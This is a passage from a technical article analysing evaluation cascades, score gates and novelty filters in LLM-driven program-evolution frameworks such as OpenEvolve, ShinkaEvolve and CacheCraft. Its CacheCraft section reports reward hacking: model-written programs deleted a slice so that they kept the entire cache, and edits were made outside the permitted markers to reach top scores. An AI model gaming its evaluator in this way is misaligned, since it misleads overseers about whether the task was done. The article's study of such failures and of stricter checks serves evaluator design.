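stage three: combined_score = 2 + s3

The thresholds then have to be 0.5 and 1.75, because with the default 0.75 every candidate that completed stage two would pass the second gate. A now scores 0.42, B 2.64, C 1.74 and D 1.80, so B comes first. A candidate that crashes in stage three can no longer outrank one that completes it, because D keeps a score from the stage-two range and every program that completes stage three gets at least 2.

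This ranking puts a mediocre program that completed the full test above a promising one that just missed a gate. That could waste promising programs if the gates make many false rejections, but it is easier to defend than a ranking in which missing a gate can be an advantage. If the plain result is also used as a grid trait, the author should return it under another name, because the jumps between score ranges would distort the cells. The author can also add a line to the prompt explaining what a score of 2.64 means.

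A smaller change handles only crashes. The author can catch errors inside the second and third stage functions and return a `combined_score` of 0, which replaces the earlier score in the merge. Timeouts need a separate time limit within the function, shorter than OpenEvolve's, because the function can't return a score once OpenEvolve has stopped waiting for it. Candidate D would then have a fitness of 0, but C would still outrank B.

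Google Cloud's advice to return a very low score when validation fails also works in OpenEvolve, as long as the score goes into `combined_score`. If stage one returns −100,000 for an invalid program, it fails the gate and ranks below all valid programs. That score would be too low for a candidate like C, which is valid and only slightly too weak to pass.

Newer versions of OpenEvolve also let users change the archive's rules in Python. The package page describes an `admit` function that decides whether a candidate can join an island and a `replace_cell` function that decides whether it replaces the program in its cell. If the last stage returns an extra metric, `full: 1`, the following rule would protect fully tested programs.

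```python
def rank(p):
    m = p.metrics
    return (m.get("full", 0), m.get("combined_score", 0))

def replace_cell(state, candidate, incumbent, island):
    return rank(candidate) > rank(incumbent)
```

Python compares the first numbers, and the second only if the first are equal. A partly tested candidate can therefore fill an empty cell or replace another partly tested one, but it can't replace a program that completed the full test. This rule applies only when programs compete for a cell. C and D keep their fitness of 0.74 and 0.80 wherever else OpenEvolve uses fitness, such as when it looks for the best program. Separate score ranges change the fitness itself, so they affect every comparison that uses it.

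An `admit` function that accepts only programs with `full: 1` would keep all partial scores out of the archive, along with near misses that the model could have repaired. If 90% of candidates stop early, the search would have only a tenth as many programs to build on. This loss seems acceptable when early scores are misleading, but serious at the start of a difficult search, when hardly any program completes the cascade.

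In any of these schemes, the author can check the final choice with little compute by running `evaluate` on the ten or so highest-ranked programs after the search. This catches a program like D before anyone uses it, though D may already have descendants by then.

### A gate at 0.01

The Agent GPA paper, on evaluating AI agents, includes an OpenEvolve configuration with a much looser gate than the defaults. Stage one scores a candidate on one trace (a record of the steps an agent took on a task) with two runs and a threshold of 0.01. Full scoring uses 15 traces with five runs.

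If the five runs apply to each trace and all runs cost the same, stage one costs 2 units and full scoring costs 75. When a share p of candidates passes, the average cost is

2 + 75p

The gate saves money if the average cost per candidate is below 75 units, which requires it to stop at least 2.7% of candidates. This is easy to meet because language models often write programs that fail outright. If 30% of candidates fail, the average cost falls to 54.5 units, a saving of about 27%. A stricter gate that passed only 20% would lower the average to 17 units, but it would have to choose those candidates based on a single trace.

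A threshold of 0.01 removes candidates that score zero or almost zero, such as programs that crash or return output in the wrong form. It doesn't remove weak ones. Suppose each run scores either 0 or 1. A candidate that succeeds with probability q on the trace then passes with probability

1 − (1 − q)²

A candidate that succeeds one time in ten has a 19% chance of passing, and one that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance. The default threshold of 0.5 would be no stricter here. Two pass-or-fail runs can average only 0, 0.5 or 1, so both thresholds stop only the candidates that fail twice. The exact value matters only if runs can earn partial credit.

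A candidate that gives the same answer to everything also passes if that answer happens to earn some credit on this trace. The 15 traces in the full test should expose it, and the search wastes only one full evaluation.

Even a gate this loose can reject good candidates. A candidate might handle 14 of the 15 traces perfectly but score zero on the one used in stage one. The second run protects it against bad luck, but both runs will fail if the trace itself is the problem. When all candidates are tested on the same trace, the gate rejects every candidate with this weakness, however good it is otherwise. Running two different traces once each would take the same number of runs and make such rejections less likely, but it would protect less against bad luck.

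The low threshold helps with mixed scores. A candidate that stops at this gate has a score below 0.01, so it can't outrank any fully tested program worth keeping. Candidates that fail later are still a problem, and using a single trace makes it worse, because a candidate can easily get a perfect early score by chance. With runs that score 0 or 1, a candidate that succeeds half the time has a 25% chance of getting 1.0 in stage one. If full scoring then crashes or times out and the evaluator doesn't catch it, that 1.0 becomes the candidate's fitness.

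## ShinkaEvolve: filtering candidates before they run

An OpenEvolve gate compares scores, so a candidate has to run at least once before the gate can stop it. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source framework from the company Sakana AI, does most of its filtering earlier, on the code itself. It is designed to find good programs with few evaluations. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a record packing of 26 circles in a unit square after only 150 samples, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. With so few samples, each run of a broken edit or a copy of an old program is a noticeable waste.

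### Three checks on the code

The language model can edit selected passages of a parent, rewrite it in full, or combine it with a second program from the archive. It may change only the code between two markers in the file. Each proposal then goes through these checks.

1. ShinkaEvolve applies the proposal to the parent and makes sure that the code outside the markers stays the same. If the proposal is invalid, the model gets a message about the error and has to try again.
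2. An embedding model converts the changeable code into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. ShinkaEvolve compares this vector with those of the programs on the same island. If even the closest match is below a threshold, for example 0.95, the candidate goes to the evaluator.
3. If the closest match is above the threshold, another language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, ShinkaEvolve rejects the candidate and samples a new one.

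The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The judge sees only candidates above the threshold, so it can rescue a candidate that the embedding comparison flagged but can't reject one that the comparison let through. Adding a judge therefore makes the filter more lenient.

The first check also partly protects the scorer. In the circle-packing file, the function that adds up the radii lies outside the markers, so a candidate can't raise its score by rewriting that function. But the check covers only the program's text, not what the changed code does when it runs.

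### Copies and small edits

The novelty filter rejects programs that resemble existing ones, regardless of quality, whereas a score gate rejects programs that perform badly. A completely new program that packs circles terribly will pass the novelty filter. The filter will probably reject a copy of the best program with renamed variables, which would pass every score gate and use up a full evaluation. Because the two kinds of filter remove different candidates, a search could use both.

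The saving depends on how often the model repeats itself. If a share r of its proposals are near-copies and one evaluation costs v, a perfect filter saves

v·r / (1 − r)

for every new program the search evaluates. With r at 20% and an evaluation of 60 minutes, that is 15 minutes per new program. Like a cascade, the filter doesn't save any model calls, and it adds the cost of the embeddings and the judge. Lange and colleagues don't report what share of proposals their filter rejected.

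When the filter wrongly rejects a candidate, the candidate is typically a small but important edit. The circle-packing program that ShinkaEvolve found contains a loop of 250 search steps and a "cooling rate" of 0.995, which controls how quickly the program stops accepting worse packings. Changing either number could improve the result while leaving almost all of the text the same, as could correcting a wrong sign. One changed line makes up a smaller part of a long program, so a fixed threshold is probably stricter for long programs than for short ones.

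Such a rejection can also recur, because if the model proposes the same correction again, the parent is usually still on the island and the similarity is just as high. Passage edits must be especially vulnerable, since they leave most of the parent unchanged. They made up 45% of proposals in the circle-packing settings and 60% in two other experiments. The judge is meant to recognise useful edits, but it has to predict from the code alone whether a change will matter.

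The current defaults include a looser similarity threshold, 0.99, and allow up to three attempts to produce a novel program, according to PyPI's *Automated Scientific Evolution*, the page for the ShinkaEvolve package. The page lists no default judge model, so users who want one have to choose it.

### How much the novelty filter helps

Lange and colleagues tested the filter on circle packing with three versions of the search. One accepted every proposal, one rejected those with an embedding similarity above 0.95, and one added the judge to that check. They describe the gain from the embedding comparison as "substantial" and the further gain from the judge as "marginal". They plot the results as curves, but the text doesn't give final scores or the number of runs behind each curve.

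The number of runs matters because the same search can give different results each time. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve on one problem three times with its original prompt, which contains expert hints, and three times with a prompt that had few hints. All three runs with the original prompt reached the published result, but only one of the three with few hints did. If each version in the filter experiment ran only once, luck could account for part of the gap.

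Gideoni and colleagues, one of whom works at Sakana AI, also compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods that have no novelty filter, on nine mathematical problems at $20 per problem. The simpler of the two samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The other prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six.

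This comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, because the methods differ in many other ways and ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem. Still, if near-copies were a major problem for these searches, independent sampling should have done badly, since nothing stops it from producing the same program twice. Lange and colleagues tested the filter only on circle packing, one of the three problems where ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods. I expect the filter to help on some problems, but the evidence doesn't show how much it helps or that the gain carries over to others.

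### A correctness flag, but no score gate

ShinkaEvolve has one filter that acts after a candidate runs. According to Sakana AI's *Getting Started*, the user writes a function that checks the program's output and returns true or false, with an error message if something is wrong. ShinkaEvolve discards programs marked false. Tessl's *shinka setup*, a guide to setting up new tasks, tells users to confirm that the evaluator has saved the true-or-false result and any error message in `correct.json`. As in OpenEvolve, the fitness is a number called `combined_score`.

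Neither the paper nor Sakana AI's guide describes a score-based gate like OpenEvolve's stage functions and thresholds, or a rule that stops a weak candidate partway through its tests. Users can write stages into their own evaluation script, and a later study added a score cascade to ShinkaEvolve to compare it with full scoring. Users who add stages have to decide what to return for a candidate that stops early. Marking it incorrect removes it from the search, along with any useful ideas in it, while returning its early score mixes early and full scores, which causes problems in OpenEvolve.

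The flag is only as strict as the user's check. For the main circle-packing run, Lange and colleagues used a check that tolerated errors of up to 0.000001, then verified the winning solution exactly. Shrinking every radius by 0.00000001 was enough to make it valid, and the sum of the radii stayed at 2.63598.

The tolerance alone could not have produced the record. Reducing all 26 radii by 0.000001 would repair any packing that the loose check accepts and would lower the sum by only 0.000026, whereas ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 by about 0.00012. When Lange and colleagues used the exact check throughout the search, they reached nearly the same sum but needed more samples. A slightly loose check can therefore make a search faster, if an exact check follows and the possible error is small compared with the improvement.

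### Agent scaffolds and 30 exam questions

The exact check works because a packing either fits or doesn't. Lange and colleagues also evolved agent scaffolds, whose scores are uncertain. The scaffolds had to solve questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using at most ten calls per question to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. Each candidate answered all 30 questions three times, and the search ran for 75 generations.

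The winning scaffold makes seven calls to the model. Three "experts" solve the problem in different ways, three reviewers criticise the solutions, and an editor writes the final answer. According to *ShinkaEvolve*, a summary on the site Paper Notes, the scaffold's accuracy on the 2024 questions is 34.4%. A single call scored 18.4%, and a majority vote among five answers scored 24.4%. Out of 90 answers, 34.4% is 31 correct, nine more than at the majority vote's rate.

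Lange and colleagues then tested the scaffold on questions from other years. They report smaller gains on the 2023 questions, which the model may have seen in training, and larger gains on the 2025 questions. They take the larger gains as a sign that the scaffold generalises. They give the accuracies only in a chart.

Gideoni and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after adding results for another search method, independent sampling and majority votes to the published ShinkaEvolve accuracies. From 2024 to 2025, the accuracy of every scaffold found by automated search fell by more than 10%, while that of the majority votes fell by only about 5%. On the 2025 questions, all the searched scaffolds did worse than a majority vote. The drop in the majority votes' accuracy suggests that the 2025 exam was harder, but a harder exam doesn't explain why the searched scaffolds' accuracy fell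 more.

Part of the reason is probably luck in the 2024 scores. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that, for a majority vote among five answers, it takes more than 60 evaluations of each question to bring the standard deviation of the accuracy down to 0.5 percentage points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three it would be about

0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points

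About 60 of ShinkaEvolve's 75 generations produced a scaffold that could be scored. If 60 equally good scaffolds each have a random error of this size, on average the highest score will be too high by about 2.3 standard deviations, or 5 points. Real scaffolds differ in quality, which reduces this effect, but it is still large enough to account for much of the extra drop.

When Gideoni and colleagues rescored the winning scaffolds with ten evaluations instead of three, the 2024 accuracies of all the automated methods fell. ShinkaEvolve no longer had a clear advantage over independent sampling. The probability that a single run of its scaffold would beat a single run of the scaffold from independent sampling was 0.49.

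Their remedy is a two-level evaluation cascade in which every scaffold gets a short test and only the best 20% get more repetitions. If the short test uses three repetitions and the longer one ten, each scaffold takes an average of 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 repetitions instead of 10, in line with their estimate that the cascade halves the cost.

They applied this to independent sampling and chose the scaffold whose single run was most likely to beat single runs of all its rivals. This scaffold did better than every scaffold found without the more robust evaluation, and about as well as a majority vote among ten answers. The first level only had to place a good scaffold in the top fifth, which is much easier than identifying the best one from three noisy runs. But more repetitions can't correct for the choice of questions.

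### Public and private contest tests

The other experiment used ALE-Bench LITE, a set of ten optimization problems from programming contests on the site AtCoder. Lange and colleagues started with the best programs from ALE-Agent, an earlier AI system, and evolved them for 50 generations with the public test score as fitness. They then submitted the program with the best public score for each problem to the private tests, which determined the final score.

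The average private score was 1923.5, about 2.3% higher than the starting programs' average, which Paper Notes gives as 1879.3. The largest success was on a problem about catching mackerel and avoiding sardines with a polygonal net, where the score rose from 2,880 to 3,140. That increase would have moved the program from fifth to second place in the original contest.

To check for overfitting, Lange and colleagues also submitted the five programs with the best public scores for each problem and kept the highest private score. The average rose only to 1927.0, and they conclude that there is no significant evidence of overfitting to the public tests. This shows that the public score was a good way to choose among the leading programs, but the average would also have barely risen if all five were close relatives that had overfitted equally. Comparing the gains over the starting program on the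 public and private tests would be a more direct check, but the paper doesn't state the public scores.

The 2.3% gain is better evidence because it comes from tests that the search did not use. But an average over ten problems can hide a bad result on one of them, like the private-test loss that Pelleriti and colleagues saw with ShinkaEvolve.

The evolved programs stayed close to the ones they started from, and most of the gains came from details such as storing intermediate results. A novelty filter might reject edits like these. The settings for this experiment show that the filter was off, and the paper doesn't explain why.

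In Gideoni and colleagues' own comparison on the ten problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. One explanation they suggest is that passage edits are less efficient than full rewrites when the budget is small. They compared the methods only on the public tests, so the result shows how well each method raises the score available to it during the search.

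## CacheCraft: pass rates and a program that scored well by keeping everything

The AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve papers don't report how many candidates pass each check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for CacheCraft, a search that runs on OpenEvolve. It also describes three runs in which the highest-scoring program skipped the task altogether.

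### Discarding most of a model's cache

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word) in each of its layers. It stores them in the KV cache and rereads the cache for every token it generates. The cache grows in proportion to prompt length. According to the documentation of NVIDIA's *kvpress*, the library CacheCraft uses to test its candidates, the cache for a million tokens takes up to 330 GB of memory with Llama 3.1-70B.

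An eviction rule shrinks the cache by discarding the entries for some tokens before the model starts to answer. The compression ratio r is the share discarded, so at r = 0.88, 12% of the cache remains. It is hard to predict which tokens the answer will need. Each CacheCraft candidate uses two functions to choose them. `score_tokens` scores every token using data such as the attention it received, and `select_tokens_to_keep` returns the positions of the tokens to keep.

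The search measures accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of 13 synthetic tasks with long texts. According to *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025), eight of the tasks hide random facts in unrelated text and test whether the model can retrieve them. In the others, the model has to find the most common words, answer questions about a paragraph or follow chains of variables. In an example from *RULER* (2024), the text contains the lines "VAR X1 = 12345" and "VAR X2 = X1", and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345.

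The complete benchmark is slow to run. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) reports about 9 GPU-hours for one run with texts of 32,000 tokens. CacheCraft searches with texts of about 4,000 tokens and uses only a sample of the questions.

### The stages and their pass rates

The cascade has three stages.

1. Stage 0 checks that the program parses as Python and that its imports work. Nearly all valid output from the model passes.
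2. Stage 1 runs the candidate on 2% of RULER. To pass, it needs an average score of at least 45.0 out of 100. About 30 to 40% of the candidates that get this far pass.
3. Stage 2 runs the candidate on a larger, held-out sample, either 5% or 10% of RULER.

*Ruler*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, has 500 questions per task at this text length, or 6,500 in all. If CacheCraft used the same version, Stage 1 has 130 questions, about ten per task, and Stage 2 has 325 or 650.

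The size of the Stage 2 sample depends on the run.

| Run | Purpose | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V5 | main run, which produced the published rule | 2% | 5% or 10% |
| B-Redux, four runs | 500 iterations each from a weak starting program | 2% | 5% |
| v3b | one long run of 1,500 iterations | 2% | 10% |

For V5, the main text and a summary of the run both give 5%. The reproducibility checklist in Appendix C gives 10% for every run except B-Redux. The 5% figure seems more likely, because both passages that give it refer specifically to the main run.

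Besides the 30 to 40% pass rate, Poudel and colleagues also state that only about 12% of generated programs survive Stage 1, and they give the same 12% for the share of model outputs in v3b that survive the whole cascade. Both figures could be right if they are shares of different totals. The 30 to 40% is a share of the candidates that passed Stage 0, while the 12% may be a share of all replies, including those from which OpenEvolve could not build a working program. If about a third of the replies gave a valid program and 35% of those passed Stage 1, the overall rate would be about 12%. Alternatively, v3b may have had a lower pass rate because it started from a weaker program.

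How much a threshold of 45 filters out depends on the starting program. V5 started from one that already scored about 91.2 at r = 0.83, and the run raised this by only about 0.2, by adjusting three weights. Small changes to such a program will rarely lower its score below 45. The running time is also consistent with most candidates passing the gate, though slow model calls could also explain it. V5 took about 8.5 minutes per iteration, and by the paper's timings a model call plus both scoring stages takes 6.5 to 9.5 minutes.

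In another run, no candidate passed Stage 1. The starting program scored tokens only by the size of their keys, and the best Stage 1 score after 500 iterations was 6.2. If only candidates that pass Stage 1 can enter the archive, as the paper states, the search could build only on the starting program. A lower threshold would have let it keep small improvements, although these might not have led to further gains.

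Chance variation from the choice of questions is a smaller problem. If the 130 questions are independent and each answer is right or wrong, the Stage 1 score of a candidate with a true score of 60 has a standard error of about 4.3 points. That candidate will almost never score below 45 by chance, and a candidate good enough to compete with the V5 program is even less likely to.

### Where the eightfold saving comes from

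Poudel and colleagues claim that the cascade cut compute about eightfold in v3b, compared with a "hypothetical full-evaluation strategy". They didn't run a search without the cascade, so the figure is a calculation. They also don't define full evaluation.

The sample sizes are enough to redo the calculation. Let one unit be the cost of running 1% of RULER. Stage 1 then costs 2 units and Stage 2 costs 10. The reported times, 60 to 90 seconds for Stage 1 and 300 to 450 seconds for Stage 2, have the same ratio. Stage 0 costs almost nothing. With a pass rate of 12%, the average candidate costs

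2 + 0.12 × 10 = 3.2 units

With a pass rate of 35%, it uses 5.5 units. How much this saves depends on what the search would otherwise have run on every candidate.

| Meaning of "full evaluation" | Cost per candidate | Saving if 12% pass | Saving if 35% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Stage 2 sample | 10 units | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| both samples | 12 units | 3.8 times | 2.2 times |
| all of RULER | 100 units | 31 times | 18 times |

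None of these is close to eight. But 1/0.12 is 8.3, which suggests that the claim is based only on how many Stage 2 runs the gate avoided. It holds if full evaluation means running the Stage 2 sample for every candidate and if Stage 1 takes no time. In fact, Stage 1 takes 2 of the 3.2 units of scoring time, or more than 60%.

The right-hand column may be more realistic even for v3b. The gate saves GPU time only on programs that would otherwise have gone through Stage 2. If many of the rejected 88% were broken programs that never ran, they wouldn't have used GPU time without the cascade either.

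The 31-fold saving is relative to running all of RULER on each candidate, which the search never does. A factor of 10 comes from using a 10% sample as the last stage, which a search could do without any gates. The gate accounts for the remaining factor of 3.1.

These estimates cover scoring only. A model call adds about 30 seconds, so at the midpoints of the reported times, an average iteration should take 150 seconds with the cascade and 405 seconds, or 2.7 times as long, with Stage 2 alone. At 150 seconds each, 1,500 iterations would take less than three days. v3b reportedly took about three weeks, so the stage timings explain only a small part of its duration.

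### How the early score counts after the gate

In many cascades, an early score matters only at its gate. CacheCraft also includes it in the fitness of every candidate that completes Stage 2:

fitness = 0.25·S1 + 0.75·S2

where S1 and S2 are the scores from Stage 1 and Stage 2. Two invented candidates show the effect.

| Candidate | S1 | S2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 88 | 89.75 |
| B | 85 | 90 | 88.75 |

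B did better on the larger sample, but A ranks higher. This happens whenever A's lead in Stage 1 is more than three times its deficit in Stage 2. Survivors have Stage 1 scores between 45 and 100, so the early stage can move a candidate's fitness by up to 13.75 points. A Stage 2 difference must exceed 18 points to outweigh the maximum shift.

Reusing the Stage 1 score can be reasonable, because it adds evidence without further evaluation if the two samples don't overlap. With 130 questions in Stage 1 and 325 in Stage 2, a plain average over all the questions would give Stage 1 a weight of 29%, close to the 25% in the formula. With 650 questions in Stage 2, that weight would be 17%, so the formula counts each Stage 1 question about 1.7 times as much as a Stage 2 question.

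If every candidate gets the same 130 questions, a long search can overfit by gradually finding programs that suit those questions. A higher S1 doesn't help a program that has already passed the gate if S1 counts only there, but with the formula, every four points gained in Stage 1 still add one point to its fitness.

The archive may not have used this formula throughout. In the paper's description of the archive, fitness is the Stage 2 score when a new program competes for a cell, and by that rule B would replace A.

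The claim that only Stage 2 survivors enter the archive is also doubtful. Poudel and colleagues analysed 621 programs with simple scoring formulas from the archives of 13 runs. Only 39 had scored 25 or more in Stage 1, so the other 582 cannot have passed a gate at 45. OpenEvolve normally archives candidates that stop early, so here too the archive may have compared Stage 1 scores with the combined fitness of fully tested programs.

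### A program that discarded nothing

The four B-Redux runs tested whether evolution could find a rule like the published one from a distant starting point. Two of them produced programs that scored 95.6 on all of RULER at r = 0.88, compared with 95.7 for the same model with its complete cache. At this ratio, the published rule, FRC, scored about 84.5, and the best hand-designed rule scored about 70.5.

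The programs that appeared to discard 88% of the cache with almost no loss of accuracy were actually keeping every token. Poudel and colleagues discovered this when they became suspicious of such a remarkable result and inspected which tokens the programs kept. The cause was a small edit to the last line of `select_tokens_to_keep`.

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # before the edit
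return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # after the edit
```

k is the number of tokens the program may keep. The function `np.argpartition` rearranges the positions of all the tokens so that the k with the highest scores come last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those k. Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, have the scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and k is 2. The function might return the positions 2, 0, 4, 3, 1, and the slice would keep tokens 3 and 1. Without the slice, the program returns all five positions.

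For a prompt of 4,096 tokens at r = 0.88, the program should have kept 491 tokens, but it kept all 4,096. The code that compressed the cache used whatever list it received, and the evaluator scored only the answers. A program that did not compress the cache therefore got the best score in the run.

When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing slice and reran both programs on the full benchmark, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The low second score is not surprising, because once a program keeps every token, its token scores no longer affect the result, and selection can't favor a good scoring formula over a bad one. Any later change to the formula would have left the score at 95.6.

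The long run, v3b, failed in the same way. At iteration 1,073 its best program used the same three signals as FRC and scored 90.51 in Stage 1 and 90.70 in Stage 2. At iteration 1,264 a program without the slice scored 96.06 and 95.61. The fitness formula gives this faulty program 95.7 and the earlier one 90.7, so the faulty program took first place, and the search did not retain the earlier one. Poudel and colleagues treat the program from iteration 1,073 as the result of the run.

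The v3b rules in Appendix C include a token-count check that would have rejected the faulty program. But the paper attributes the failure to a rule that the evaluator didn't enforce. Elsewhere it describes v3b as older than the B-Redux runs, so the rule may have been in the task description before anyone added it to the evaluator.

### Why a larger sample would not have caught it

A larger sample reduces the random error in a score. For a program with a true accuracy of 95.7%, the standard error is about 1.8 points with 130 questions, 0.8 with 650 and 0.25 with 6,500. But this program really does answer about 95.7% of the questions correctly, because the model still has its whole cache. More questions only make it more certain that the program will outscore every program that does discard part of the cache. The two B-Redux programs still scored 95.6 on the complete benchmark.

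The task requires answering correctly and keeping only k tokens. RULER measures correctness. The program's own code was supposed to enforce the token limit, but the model could change that code. Every scoring stage had this gap, so later stages added no protection against it.

The evaluator can test the missing requirement directly by counting the positions in the returned list and comparing the number with k. This check takes almost no time, has no sampling error and detects the violation on the program's first question, whatever the model answers. It can also run in the earliest scoring stage, before the program uses up a Stage 2 evaluation.

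The check would be even more useful against a less obvious fault. FRC scores about 84.5 when it keeps 12% of the cache and 92.9 when it keeps 20%. A program that kept 20% instead of 12% at r = 0.88 could therefore gain about eight points and still score below the uncompressed model, so its score might not look suspicious. But the check would catch the fault, because the program would return 819 positions instead of 491.

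Finding other weaknesses requires a different test. FRC concentrates on recent parts of the text, which suits RULER but not every use of a long prompt. On LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, it scored 0.187 at r = 0.83, while a hand-designed rule called ExpectedAttention scored 0.264. On texts of more than 32,000 tokens, FRC scored zero. Counting the kept tokens or adding RULER questions would not reveal this weakness, because FRC keeps the right number of tokens and does well on RULER.

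### The repair and its gaps

Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to check the output at every stage before it assigns a quality score. A rule that selects single tokens must return exactly k positions, all different and all within the prompt. If it breaks any of these conditions, the evaluator classifies its output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. High accuracy therefore can't make up for an invalid output, as it could if the evaluator subtracted a penalty.

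The conditions are looser for rules that keep whole chunks, as FRC does with chunks of 20 tokens. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens at r = 0.88, FRC keeps 24 chunks, or at most 480 tokens, so a check for exactly 491 tokens would reject it. The main text instead requires a program to return at least one position, with no duplicates, all within the prompt, and the same number for every prompt in a batch. A program that returns every token meets all four conditions, so they give enough protection only if the code that selects the chunks stays fixed.

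The evaluator could close this gap by rejecting any program that keeps more than k tokens plus one chunk, in this case 511. Poudel and colleagues propose a check for programs that keep the whole prompt, but this upper limit would also catch one that keeps 20% of it.

In v3b, `select_tokens_to_keep` was meant to stay fixed and lay outside the markers that show which part of the file the model may edit. The model edited it anyway. The version of OpenEvolve used for the run applied the edit, and its default prompt didn't mention the markers. Poudel and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to the prompt and changing about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the markers, similar to ShinkaEvolve's first check. Their revised rules for later searches include rejecting such edits, but none of the published results use those rules.

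They interpret reward hacking as a sign that the evaluator lacks a rule, and they would add the rule and continue with the same kind of search. Similarly, they treat a search that stops improving as a reason to reconsider the starting program or the data available to it. This view is convincing for the missing slice, because the requirement was clear from the start and easy to check. The configuration already contained the compression ratio, and the evaluator only had to compare it with the output.

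A practical weakness of the approach is that someone has to notice the failure first. Here the score was almost identical to the uncompressed model's, and the researchers knew how much accuracy other rules lost. For future searches, they advise checking the shape, number and range of outputs directly rather than relying on the benchmark score to reveal mistakes. An author can write such checks before the first run by listing everything the task requires and marking which requirements the score measures.

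## A controlled comparison of cascades with full scoring

Poudel and colleagues calculated what CacheCraft's cascade saved, but they did not run the same search without it. Luo and colleagues ran searches with and without a cascade, using the same models, tasks and number of proposals, and then tested the chosen programs on questions the search had not used.

### The design

The candidates are agent scaffolds for four benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers draw on several documents, and HoVer consists of claims to check against several documents. DROP tests reading comprehension with questions that require steps such as counting, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each benchmark has 300 items for the search and a separate test set of 300 (294 for IFBench).

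The searches run on ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, another framework that evolves programs from their scores. Every run starts from the same program and makes 80 proposals. Each combination of benchmark, framework and scoring strategy has three runs with different seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the scaffolds, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the questions.

The cascade first scores each candidate on 20% of the search items, or 60 questions. Only candidates that meet a "top-25% threshold" are then scored on all 300. A simpler strategy has no gate and scores every candidate on a random half of the items. Two other strategies give the search no scores. One returns the last valid program, and the other compares the finished candidates by successive halving. EvalAlloc is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

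The table gives the average test score over the four benchmarks. Cost is the number of test runs used, as a share of the number needed to score every proposal on all 300 items.

| Strategy | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 0.5039 | 0% | 0.5908 | 0% |
| Halving after the search only | 0.6776 | 22.0% | 0.6395 | 23.1% |
| Random half | 0.6908 | 42.4% | 0.6894 | 49.3% |
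| Cascade | 0.6948 | 46.6% | 0.7006 | 56.0% |
| Full scoring | 0.6973 | 84.4% | 0.7091 | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.7084 | 43.8% | 0.7226 | 46.4% |

The cascade reduced the cost by about 45% compared with full scoring in both frameworks. Its average score was 0.0025 lower on ShinkaEvolve (less than one question in 300) and 0.0085 lower on AdaEvolve (two to three questions in 300).

### Which differences the data can support

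The averages hide large differences between benchmarks and between seeds. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

| Benchmark | ShinkaEvolve, cascade | ShinkaEvolve, full | AdaEvolve, cascade | AdaEvolve, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.864 ± 0.014 | 0.883 ± 0.016 | 0.820 ± 0.040 | 0.884 ± 0.016 |
| HotpotQA | 0.718 ± 0.014 | 0.713 ± 0.007 | 0.738 ± 0.036 | 0.727 ± 0.030 |
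| HoVer | 0.729 ± 0.038 | 0.727 ± 0.018 | 0.792 ± 0.109 | 0.773 ± 0.090 |
| IFBench | 0.468 ± 0.021 | 0.466 ± 0.029 | 0.452 ± 0.022 | 0.452 ± 0.012 |

DROP accounts for the cascade's entire deficit. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the cascade scores slightly higher than full scoring in both frameworks.

The largest gap is on DROP with AdaEvolve, where the cascade scored 0.8204 and full scoring 0.8840, a difference of about 19 questions in 300. Even the random half beat the cascade, scoring 0.8759 at a lower cost. The gap between the cascade and full scoring is about 2.6 standard errors, based on the published standard deviations. With only three runs per strategy, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten, and this is the largest of eight comparisons. But the cascade also scored lower than full scoring on DROP with ShinkaEvolve, which is some reason to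 suspect that it does worse on this benchmark. Luo and colleagues don't explain why it might.

The overall averages are even weaker evidence. If the runs are independent, the difference is 0.0025 on ShinkaEvolve, with a standard error of about 0.009, and 0.0085 on AdaEvolve, with a standard error of about 0.023. A difference of 0.0085 would reach two standard errors only with about 85 seeds per strategy. The results also don't establish that the cascade is as good as full scoring, since they are compatible with a true loss of 0.04 on AdaEvolve. The cascade's leads over the random half, 0.0040 on ShinkaEvolve and 0.0112 on AdaEvolve, are also too small to interpret.

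The comparison shows that the search needs some scores. Without any, the average was 0.19 lower than with full scoring on ShinkaEvolve and 0.12 lower on AdaEvolve, both differences of more than three standard errors. The savings are also clear, because they don't depend on small differences in accuracy.

Even a reliable ranking at 80 proposals might not hold for shorter or longer searches. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) compared three search strategies on five optimization tasks, using many combinations of seeds and iterations. The ranking changed with the budget, and on one task the strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared search strategies rather than scoring strategies.

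### Why the cascade cost more than 40%

If a quarter of the candidates pass the gate and full scoring reuses their first 60 results, the cascade should cost

20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%

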